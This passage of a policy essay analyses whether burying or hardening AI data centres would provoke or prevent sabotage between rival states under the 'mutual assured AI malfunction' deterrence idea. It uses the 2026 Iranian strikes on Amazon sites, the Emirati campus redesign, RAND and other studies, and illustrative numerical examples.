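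Inference may be taking up a growing share of all compute, which would make it a poorer guide to what a site is for. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, but also an earlier study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear.

### Which vulnerability keeps the peace

Under MAIM, each side's AI projects are exposed to attack, as its cities are under nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a government seeking a monopoly on advanced AI would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it was complete. A government that expects this has reason to hold back. It may also let inspectors in, so that rivals do not have to rely on spying to decide whether a project is dangerous. The resulting stalemate would need no long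 treaty negotiation, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend it to last for decades.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage as a series of escalating steps that rivals could take. Spies would first learn about the project. Hackers or insiders might then quietly spoil the training run, so that the finished model performed badly and nobody knew why. Open cyberattacks on the site's cooling or on nearby power plants would come next, followed by missiles or bombs, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. According to the paper, physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

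A government that fortified its project would remove part of this threat, and with it part of its own reason for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortification for this reason. They liken it to the missile defences that the superpowers restricted in 1972, because protecting a training site, like protecting a city, lets the owner do what it otherwise would not dare to do.

MAIM also gives a reason to harden some data centres, as missile silos were hardened. It works only if rivals keep the ability to sabotage AI projects. If a government's best hackers are AI agents, the chips that run those agents are part of its response to a bid for dominance, and the owner of a monopoly project would want to destroy them first. By MAIM's logic, those chips should be hard to destroy. Its case against fortification is strongest for training sites and for large sites that could become training sites.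 Hendrycks and colleagues write about "massive datacenters", and they want rivals to spare those that merely run consumer services.

### Protection from thieves and protection from bombs

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes very heavily protected sites for running trained models that governments need for national security and emergencies. The sites are meant to keep the most capable foreign intelligence services from stealing, tampering with or misusing the models. Engineers would divide each site into strictly separate parts and connect some of them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. They would also use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a component does what its designers specified. RAND thinks governments could build such sites today with proven technology.

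Because these measures would not stop a bomb and thirty metres of granite would not stop a hacker, the two kinds of protection affect different parts of MAIM's escalation ladder. The entries in the table are inferences from how each kind works.

| Form of sabotage | Does burial help the owner? | Does RAND's kind of security help the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on staff and their devices | No | A little |
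| Quietly spoiling a training run | No | A great deal, if engineers could adapt it to training |
| Open cyberattack on the site | No | A great deal |
| Cyberattack on an outside power plant | Only if the site has its own supply | Only if the site has its own supply |
| Missiles or bombs | Yes, for the halls but not for outside power lines | No |
| Threats against other targets | No | No |

If the owner of a training site only tightened security, rivals could no longer sabotage it covertly but could still attack it by force. If the owner only buried the site, rivals could still use covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues prefer anyway. If the owner did both, rivals could only threaten other targets.

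RAND's design would probably suit a training site badly. It has fixed software, limited connections and restricted access for people, which would make any kind of research difficult, and AI researchers change their software all the time and move large amounts of data. An owner who wanted to show that a hardened site was only for command and warning could reasonably build it this way and let inspectors confirm the restrictions, although RAND proposes them for security, not reassurance.

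RAND's argument also gives some support to physical protection, because a government that needs a model in an emergency needs the model to be free of tampering and the building to be standing. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, are more concerned with the building. They think planners will have to defend the largest data centres against sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes if much of an economy comes to depend on a few dozen of them.

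In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model a competition between states in which each country expands its own AI capacity and tries to degrade the other's by attacking its chips, electricity, water, data sets or skilled workforce. They assume that a country's power in AI depends on its total computing capacity. If they are right, any large data centre is worth attacking in a war, whatever it runs.

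Iran's attacks on three Amazon sites in 2026 are the nearest thing to a test of whether exposed compute invites attack. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. But state media had an obvious reason to describe a commercial building as a military target. Iran later declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets, which fits better with Vogt and Kollars's view that the attacks were punishment. Iran was also already at war and retaliating, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether exposed compute would tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

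Most American and Chinese data centres are in their owners' home countries, where only a very aggressive enemy would attack them. The threat of retaliation gives an exposed site in Texas some of the protection that rock would. That protection is weakest when, as Schelling feared, a government already believes war is coming and wants to blind its opponent first.

### Why the case for concrete is weakest where it is most benign

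The case for hardening is strongest for inference used in command and warning, but this inference also needs hardening least. Training is easiest with all the chips in one place, whereas copies of a finished model can run independently at separate sites. A government could spread the 8,000 chips in the earlier example over 20 sites with 400 chips each. An attacker that destroyed 15 sites would leave 2,000 chips, enough to run 250 copies of the model. Minuteman silos were spaced three miles apart for the same reason.

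A rival might therefore ask why a government that could have scattered its chips chose to bury them at one large site. There are legitimate reasons to do so. Every extra site is another place where thieves could steal the model weights. Small sites in ordinary commercial buildings would also mix military work with civilian services, as Iran claimed to have found in Bahrain. Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not kill many people. That is practical for training, but Brookings notes that services answering users in real time work better close to those users.

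The suspicion is weaker for large sites. Generators inside a hill could plausibly supply 12 megawatts, but a site that needs 150 or more would have trouble hiding or protecting its power supply. Brookings doubts that even underground halls protect equipment reliably if an attacker can keep cutting the power. Burial therefore works better for a small site that runs a few important models than for one that trains them, even ignoring the cost and delay of digging.

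The table sorts the functions by what a hardened site would protect. A site that could switch between functions belongs with the most alarming one its chips and cables allow.

| What the chips do | What hardening protects | Closest comparison | What could change a rival's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | The owner's head start, until the run ends | Plant-like | A steady gap between the two sides, so that no run is decisive |
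| Run finished models as researchers, on a large scale | The speed at which the owner makes better models | Plant-like | Evidence that AI adds little to the pace of research |
| Run models for warning, command and defence of networks | The ability to notice an attack and respond to it | Silo-like | Enough spare chips for a large training run |
| Find a rival's missiles or break into its networks | A force in being that also helps with a first strike | Mixed, like heavy missiles in hard silos | Better hiding by the rival |
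| Serve businesses and the public | Income and the economy | Mixed | Total compute becoming a main source of military power |
| Store finished weights, with few or no chips | A model that copying could also protect | Silo-like | A hidden stock of chips on which to run it |

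## How long it takes to bury AI compute, and whether rivals would act first

A centrifuge hall works well inside a mountain because its machines need only about two megawatts and so give off little heat. The data centre campus that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and several American companies began building in Abu Dhabi in 2025 should draw 200 megawatts in its first part, one gigawatt in its first phase and five gigawatts when complete, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

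### Getting the heat out of the rock

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the operators of a buried one would have to get that heat to the surface. The table gives illustrative estimates of what this would take. It assumes that air leaves the halls 15 degrees warmer than it entered and moves at 10 metres a second, that stored water warms by 20 degrees, and that diesel generators turn 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity.

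| | Enrichment hall, 2 MW | Data centre, 200 MW | Data centre, 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the air shaft | 11 square metres | 1,100 square metres | 5,500 square metres |
| Water to absorb one day's heat | 2,100 cubic metres | 210,000 cubic metres | 1 million cubic metres |
| Diesel for one day | 10 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |

An enrichment hall could run for three days with its doors shut on about 6,000 cubic metres of water, two or three Olympic swimming pools, and one road tanker of fuel. A gigawatt data centre would need three million cubic metres of water and 15,000 tonnes of fuel to do the same. It therefore has to stay connected to the surface through large shafts or pipes, and to the power grid or a power station. Liquid cooling does not solve this, because the heat still has to leave the mountain.

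A mountain site can shed this much heat. The Soviet plutonium reactors inside the hill at Krasnoyarsk-26 gave off heat on a similar scale, and the Yenisei river carried it away. But a river intake or a cooling tower is outside the rock, where an attacker can reach it. Burial would mainly protect the chips, which are expensive and slow to replace. An attack on the surface equipment might stop a buried site for weeks or months, while an attack on the halls of an exposed site would also force the owner to buy new chips.

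### Two very different estimates

Hendrycks and colleagues write that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They cite no source for either figure. Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, is much more optimistic, according to Jones (2026) in the Semafor news article *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*.

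| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Larry Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Building time | Three to five times the usual time | More than 3 years, against 1.5 to 3 above ground |
| Cost | Several hundred billion dollars in total | Over $2,000 a square foot, about twice the cost above ground |
| Interest in the answer | Their proposal works only if data centres stay vulnerable | He sells bunkers |

If an ordinary data centre takes one and a half to three years to build, the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues implies that an underground one would take between four and a half and 15 years. On Hall's figures, burial at most roughly doubles the building time.

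Much of the difference in cost probably comes from what each estimate covers. Hall's price is for the shelter alone, and Jones estimates that a shelter the size of a Manhattan block would cost about $200 million before energy, cooling and servers. If a gigawatt site needs four million square feet, burying it at Hall's prices would raise the cost of the structure from $4 billion to $8 billion. That would add about 13 percent to the $30 billion budget for the first gigawatt of the Emirati project. Five gigawatts at the same price would cost $150 billion without any digging, so a total of several hundred billion dollars could be for a very large site, with most of the money spent on chips.

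Hall's estimate is a weaker guide to a site of that size. Most of his clients want something smaller than a city block, and the cheapest facility his firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, at $45 million. He acknowledges that underground sites need advanced power and cooling equipment and are harder to maintain and expand. These drawbacks matter more for AI than for most computing because owners replace AI chips every few years.

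Building times for buried nuclear plants are closer to the higher estimate. The Soviet Union began Krasnoyarsk-26 in 1950 and started its first reactor in 1958. China worked on Plant 816 for 17 years without finishing it, and Iran has been digging at Pickaxe Mountain since 2020. The comparisons are imperfect because two of the plants needed reactors and Iran was building under sanctions and, later, bombing. An owner could also save years by using an existing space. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, though none of those sites is known to approach a gigawatt.

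### The attacks on Amazon and the Emirati redesign

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region still had not fully recovered in September. The industry had prepared mainly for intruders and car bombs. John Bekisz, a security consultant, told Jones that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority".

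Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the attacks. They had intended to put the whole five-gigawatt project on one ten-square-mile campus, but four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centres around the country. The officials are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling equipment, and building some halls underground. They may put the sites with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north.

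G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. This is compatible with the reported plan, because the first gigawatt is expected to go ahead with only some modifications. The reported plan comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision or what the changes would cost.

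Dispersal probably does more than burial to make the project look harmless. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a single gigawatt site would hold about 670,000 chips and could supply the preceding section's illustrative 50 million chip-hours for a dangerous training run in about three days. Separate sites can do the same work only if their owner works out how to train one model over long distances. The project's stated purpose is also mostly inference, since the first phase is meant to give Emirati government agencies and businesses access to advanced models.

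Other kinds of protection may be cheaper. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. Jesse Marks, another analyst quoted in the article, thinks Gulf governments should defend data centres as they already defend oil refineries and desalination plants. Dubai may also put parts of its new airport underground (Warner 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*), which makes it more likely that the Emiratis are reacting to Iranian drones than hiding an AI programme.

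In the United States, two companies want to bury much smaller units. Traysar, which develops underground construction for the military, has a truck-mounted drilling rig, and Armada makes data centres in portable modules. They plan to combine the rig and the modules for secure AI, command and control, and communications, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. The US Navy has used Armada's equipment in an exercise, but the companies have not announced a military order for the buried version. Armada's largest module draws 10 megawatts and its second largest 1.77. The largest could power about 6,700 chips, enough to run some 800 copies of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, but it would need about ten months to complete the illustrative training run.

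### Protection from whom?

A site that can survive a drone may have little protection against a great power. A typical Iranian attack drone carries roughly 50 kilograms of explosive, and strong concrete under a few metres of earth can probably stop it. The American bomb that struck Fordow is made to penetrate rock, and nobody outside the Pentagon can say with confidence whether even the granite at Pickaxe Mountain would stop it. An owner who only wants to stop drones can therefore build near the surface, where Hall's prices are more plausible, without much reducing a great power's chance of destroying the site.

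How rivals should interpret the digging depends on how much protection it provides. If the Emiratis cover their halls with a few metres of concrete, Iran loses its chance to destroy them, but the United States and China do not. If they tunnel 100 metres into a mountain, everyone may lose that chance.

No government is known to have objected to the Emirati plan. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map of the campus, whose location near an air base that hosts American troops was not yet public. But the video came out months before the reports about burial, and Iran was threatening an American partnership during a war. China may have more reason to care about the site's capacity, because the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, but China has not publicly treated the redesign as a threat.

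### The case that AI has a deadline too

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja compare sabotage of AI projects with American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would put rivals in the position Iran's enemies were in. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. The center also funds the magazine that published the essay.

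They argue that a country with the only superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Russia would not believe an American promise to use such a system peacefully. The United States and China may be only months apart today, but a country that automated its AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Its rivals would have to act before that happened. A country with a weak AI industry that could not sabotage or steal its rivals' models might even prefer a preventive war.

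In their view, data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, and an owner that tried would spend time and money it needed for research. If it hardened its projects anyway, while refusing to negotiate or let rivals see what it was doing, those rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions".

This last step is doubtful because an owner who fears sabotage has a good reason to harden. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the owner is seeking dominance, and that 80 percent of such owners would harden their sites. If only 10 percent of harmless owners would do so, seeing a site go underground raises the rival's suspicion to 77 percent. If threats of sabotage have persuaded 60 percent of harmless owners to harden, the suspicion rises only to 36 percent. The more openly governments threaten data centres, the less they can learn from seeing one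 buried. (These numbers, and those in the examples that follow, are illustrative.)

Even on Hall's estimate, an underground site takes more than three years to build. In that time, its owner could complete about 12 training runs of 90 days each in exposed buildings and copy every finished model elsewhere. A rival that feared one of those models would have to act before its training run ended, regardless of progress underground. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so a bunker started alongside that research might open too late to protect it.

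Burial therefore creates an urgent deadline for rivals only under fairly narrow conditions. AI progress must be slow enough for the builders to finish first, and a later training run must still be able to produce a sudden jump in power. A site in an existing mine would be more worrying than a new tunnel because it could be ready much sooner.

Whether a rival would attack before burial also depends on its weapons. The closing-window example, in which burial reduced an attack's chance of success from 90 to 20 percent, assumed a rival whose bombs could reach the plant. A Chinese government considering a conventional attack on a data centre in Texas might put its chance of success at 30 percent even if the building stood in the open. If burial cut this to zero, the government should still wait unless its suspicion exceeded 50 percent, because an attack now would probably fail. Neither China nor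 the United States can bomb the other's homeland as easily as Israel could bomb Natanz.

### What would trigger an attack

Rivals can deter an AI project by threatening sabotage only if both sides have some idea of what would provoke it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, in which a missile launch is unmistakable and the victim can usually trace it. AI development has no equivalent event. A government could make many small advances, none of which seemed worth a war, and end up with a system that its rivals would have fought to prevent.

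Hendrycks's proposed red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research, and it would be difficult to say when a company had crossed it. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that its model leads rose sharply during 2026, but a foreign government would have struggled to identify the day this became dangerous.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this red line also comes too late. Once a company has systems that can automate research, very little separates acceptable use from a decisive advantage, and rivals would have to notice and respond almost at once. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training. He would put the red line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or when they are concentrated in data centres.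 That would be easier to monitor, but governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. The earlier line also fits his institute's aim of making a halt possible.

Vague threats can still work. The United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a military response, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid. In his later review of the arguments, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO has no precise rule about when it would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never do so. Delaney adds that a rival could make its limits clear by starting with small acts of sabotage.

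But even a vague threat requires the rival to know roughly what the owner is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that finding this out is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. Abecassis finds the supporters' answer circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade owners to accept inspections, but the threat isn't credible until rivals can see enough to know when to carry it out.

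Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, said that this could lead each side to study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that a misreading could start a conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor observation raises the risk of war, but say the race itself creates this danger and their proposals would reduce it.

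The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives may be more dangerous than its arrival, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, disagrees because competition is already making companies careless about safety. Both essays appear in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Burying data centres would be bad on either view, since it would make the race less open and put more pressure on governments that are already rushing.

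But a construction site is easier to see than a change in how researchers work. If governments cannot agree on what level of capability is dangerous, they may start reacting to tunnels instead, because tunnels can be located and dated. Tunnels would be a poor substitute for a capability threshold, since governments would react to the Emirati redesign but could miss a company automating its research in an ordinary building.

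### When an attack only buys time

An AI developer can restart a spoiled training run from its last good copy, so sabotage will often delay a project without ending it. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which sabotage stopped development. He calls this a limited sample, and players in a game do not face real losses.

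Whether delay is enough depends on how often a rival can repeat it. Suppose an owner needs another 12 months to finish a project, and each act of sabotage undoes three months of work. If the rival sabotages the project every six months, the project takes 24 months. If it does so every three months, the project never finishes. A rival that expects to keep this up can wait for better information and still act later. Hardening would make it hurry only if it expected the hardening to end all its attacks. Concrete alone would not do that, since the rival could still work through computer networks or people.

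RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to model American and Chinese choices. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest if neither sabotaged the other, but each does better by sabotaging its rival regardless of what the rival does, so both do. Later versions add powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike.

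A small example shows why repetition matters for hardening. Suppose each country gains 3 a year if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. A country that sabotages alone gains 4, and its victim gets nothing. Each country values a gain next year at nine-tenths of the same gain this year. If both hold back forever, each country's gains are worth 30. A country that sabotages first, and is in mutual sabotage every year afterwards, gets only 13, so both have reason to hold back.

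Now suppose one country will make its projects immune to every kind of sabotage by next year. It could then attack without fear of retaliation and get 4 every year. Its rival can expect a total of only 3 if it waits, all of it this year, but 13 if it attacks now and stops the hardening. If both countries became immune at the same time, neither could sabotage the other, and each would again get 3 a year. In this example, the danger comes from one side hardening before the other, much as it did when one side's silos became vulnerable first.

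### Hardening as a way to avoid war

Some analysts at RAND want governments to harden data centres for the reason they once hardened missiles. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War, when each side was safe because the other could not launch a successful first strike. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, while dispersing, defending and hardening it so that neither could expect an attack to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want a more resilient AI sector and defences against the weapons a rival's AI might produce.

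The comparison with silos works only if the data centres do not protect a rapid bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks they would not, because superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and arrive in some fields long before others. A new drug or weapon will still need testing and manufacturing. He reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rivals lose little if a training site is buried under those conditions, but if Hendrycks is right about automated research, the site could hide an extremely dangerous project.

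James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem explains why rivals attack enrichment plants, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. An attacker could not test the whole operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might still attack a data centre to save it.

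### The risk of a wider war

A government that attacks another nuclear power's data centres has to consider how that power might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile attack on American soil would be more provocative. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

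In the closing-window example, a small risk of nuclear war can be enough to deter an attack. With burial under way, attacking meant a loss of 15 for the rival and became the better choice once its suspicion passed about 18 percent. Suppose nuclear war would be 20 times as bad for the rival as letting the owner break out, and an attack carries a 1 percent risk of it. The expected loss from attacking rises to 35, and the rival should wait unless its suspicion is above 39 percent. A 2 percent risk raises that threshold to 61 percent, and with a 4 percent risk the rival should never attack.

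Hendrycks and Khoja would object to the assumption that war is 20 times worse, because they think a rival's monopoly on superintelligence could itself threaten a country's survival. If the two outcomes were equally bad, a 1 percent risk of nuclear war would add only 1 to the expected harm of attacking and change almost nothing. Much of the dispute about whether states would sabotage AI projects depends on how the two outcomes compare, and nobody can measure how bad either would be.

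Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible in any case. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues also argued that the threat might fail to deter even if rivals believed it, because a country that stops its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. It may as well continue and hope that the attacks fail. Abecassis argues that if sabotage only delays a project, rivals will feel pressure to threaten targets unrelated to AI, and those threats are much more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could at least steer a determined owner away from the riskiest research.

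Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on the dispute. He considers the case in which the United States leads and China wants to stop it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China expected that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage. If the sabotage succeeded, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. He treats the three judgments as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back.

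He lists hardened underground data centres among the reasons the United States might not back down, but adds that building them would take time and money and might let China catch up. If China did catch up, its motive to attack would weaken before burial made an attack impossible.

### Can a leader promise restraint?

Rivals would have less reason to attack if they believed that the leading country would not use its advantage against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might credibly promise this. The paper assumes only that other governments may fear that AI will make a country invincible, not that it will.

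An American promise may be sincere today but may no longer make sense to keep once the United States is so strong that nobody can punish it for breaking its word. American intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and people with unusual power may start to want different things. A company's promises would not settle the matter either. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at Go as a sign of American state power, although a private company had achieved it.

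Expensive gestures made in advance, which governments often use to show good faith, work badly here. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 20 to a government that would never abuse its advantage, and 100 to one that plans to dominate its rivals later. The second would pay for any gesture that the first would, such as an expensive aid programme, because it has even more reason to appear trustworthy until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

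A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful if it is large enough. Damage to a country's reputation probably isn't enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about having the United States put assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise. But AI might make the country so rich that even a very large deposit would seem small.

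The most reassuring measure would be to make domination impossible. The United States might, for instance, train its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and foreign governments would struggle to confirm that no secret model lacked the restriction. A model that refused might still help build a successor that did not, or invent a technology that people could use for conquest without the model's help.

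Patell and Guest think these problems are most severe if a rival is certain that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage and wants to use it. Real governments are less sure. In the closing-window example, a rival whose suspicion starts at 30 percent prefers to wait once it falls below 18 percent, so a promise that halves its suspicion is enough, even if the rival doesn't fully believe the promise. The promise also has to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

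Burial makes such a promise harder to believe, because a leader with exposed data centres gives its rivals something to attack if it breaks its word. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose fortification partly to preserve that leverage. The leverage would not last forever, since a country that gained an overwhelming advantage might soon be able to defend its exposed sites too. Exposure also requires the leader to trust that its rivals will not attack while it keeps its promise. After the strikes on Amazon, the Emiratis no longer seem willing to trust Iran in this way.
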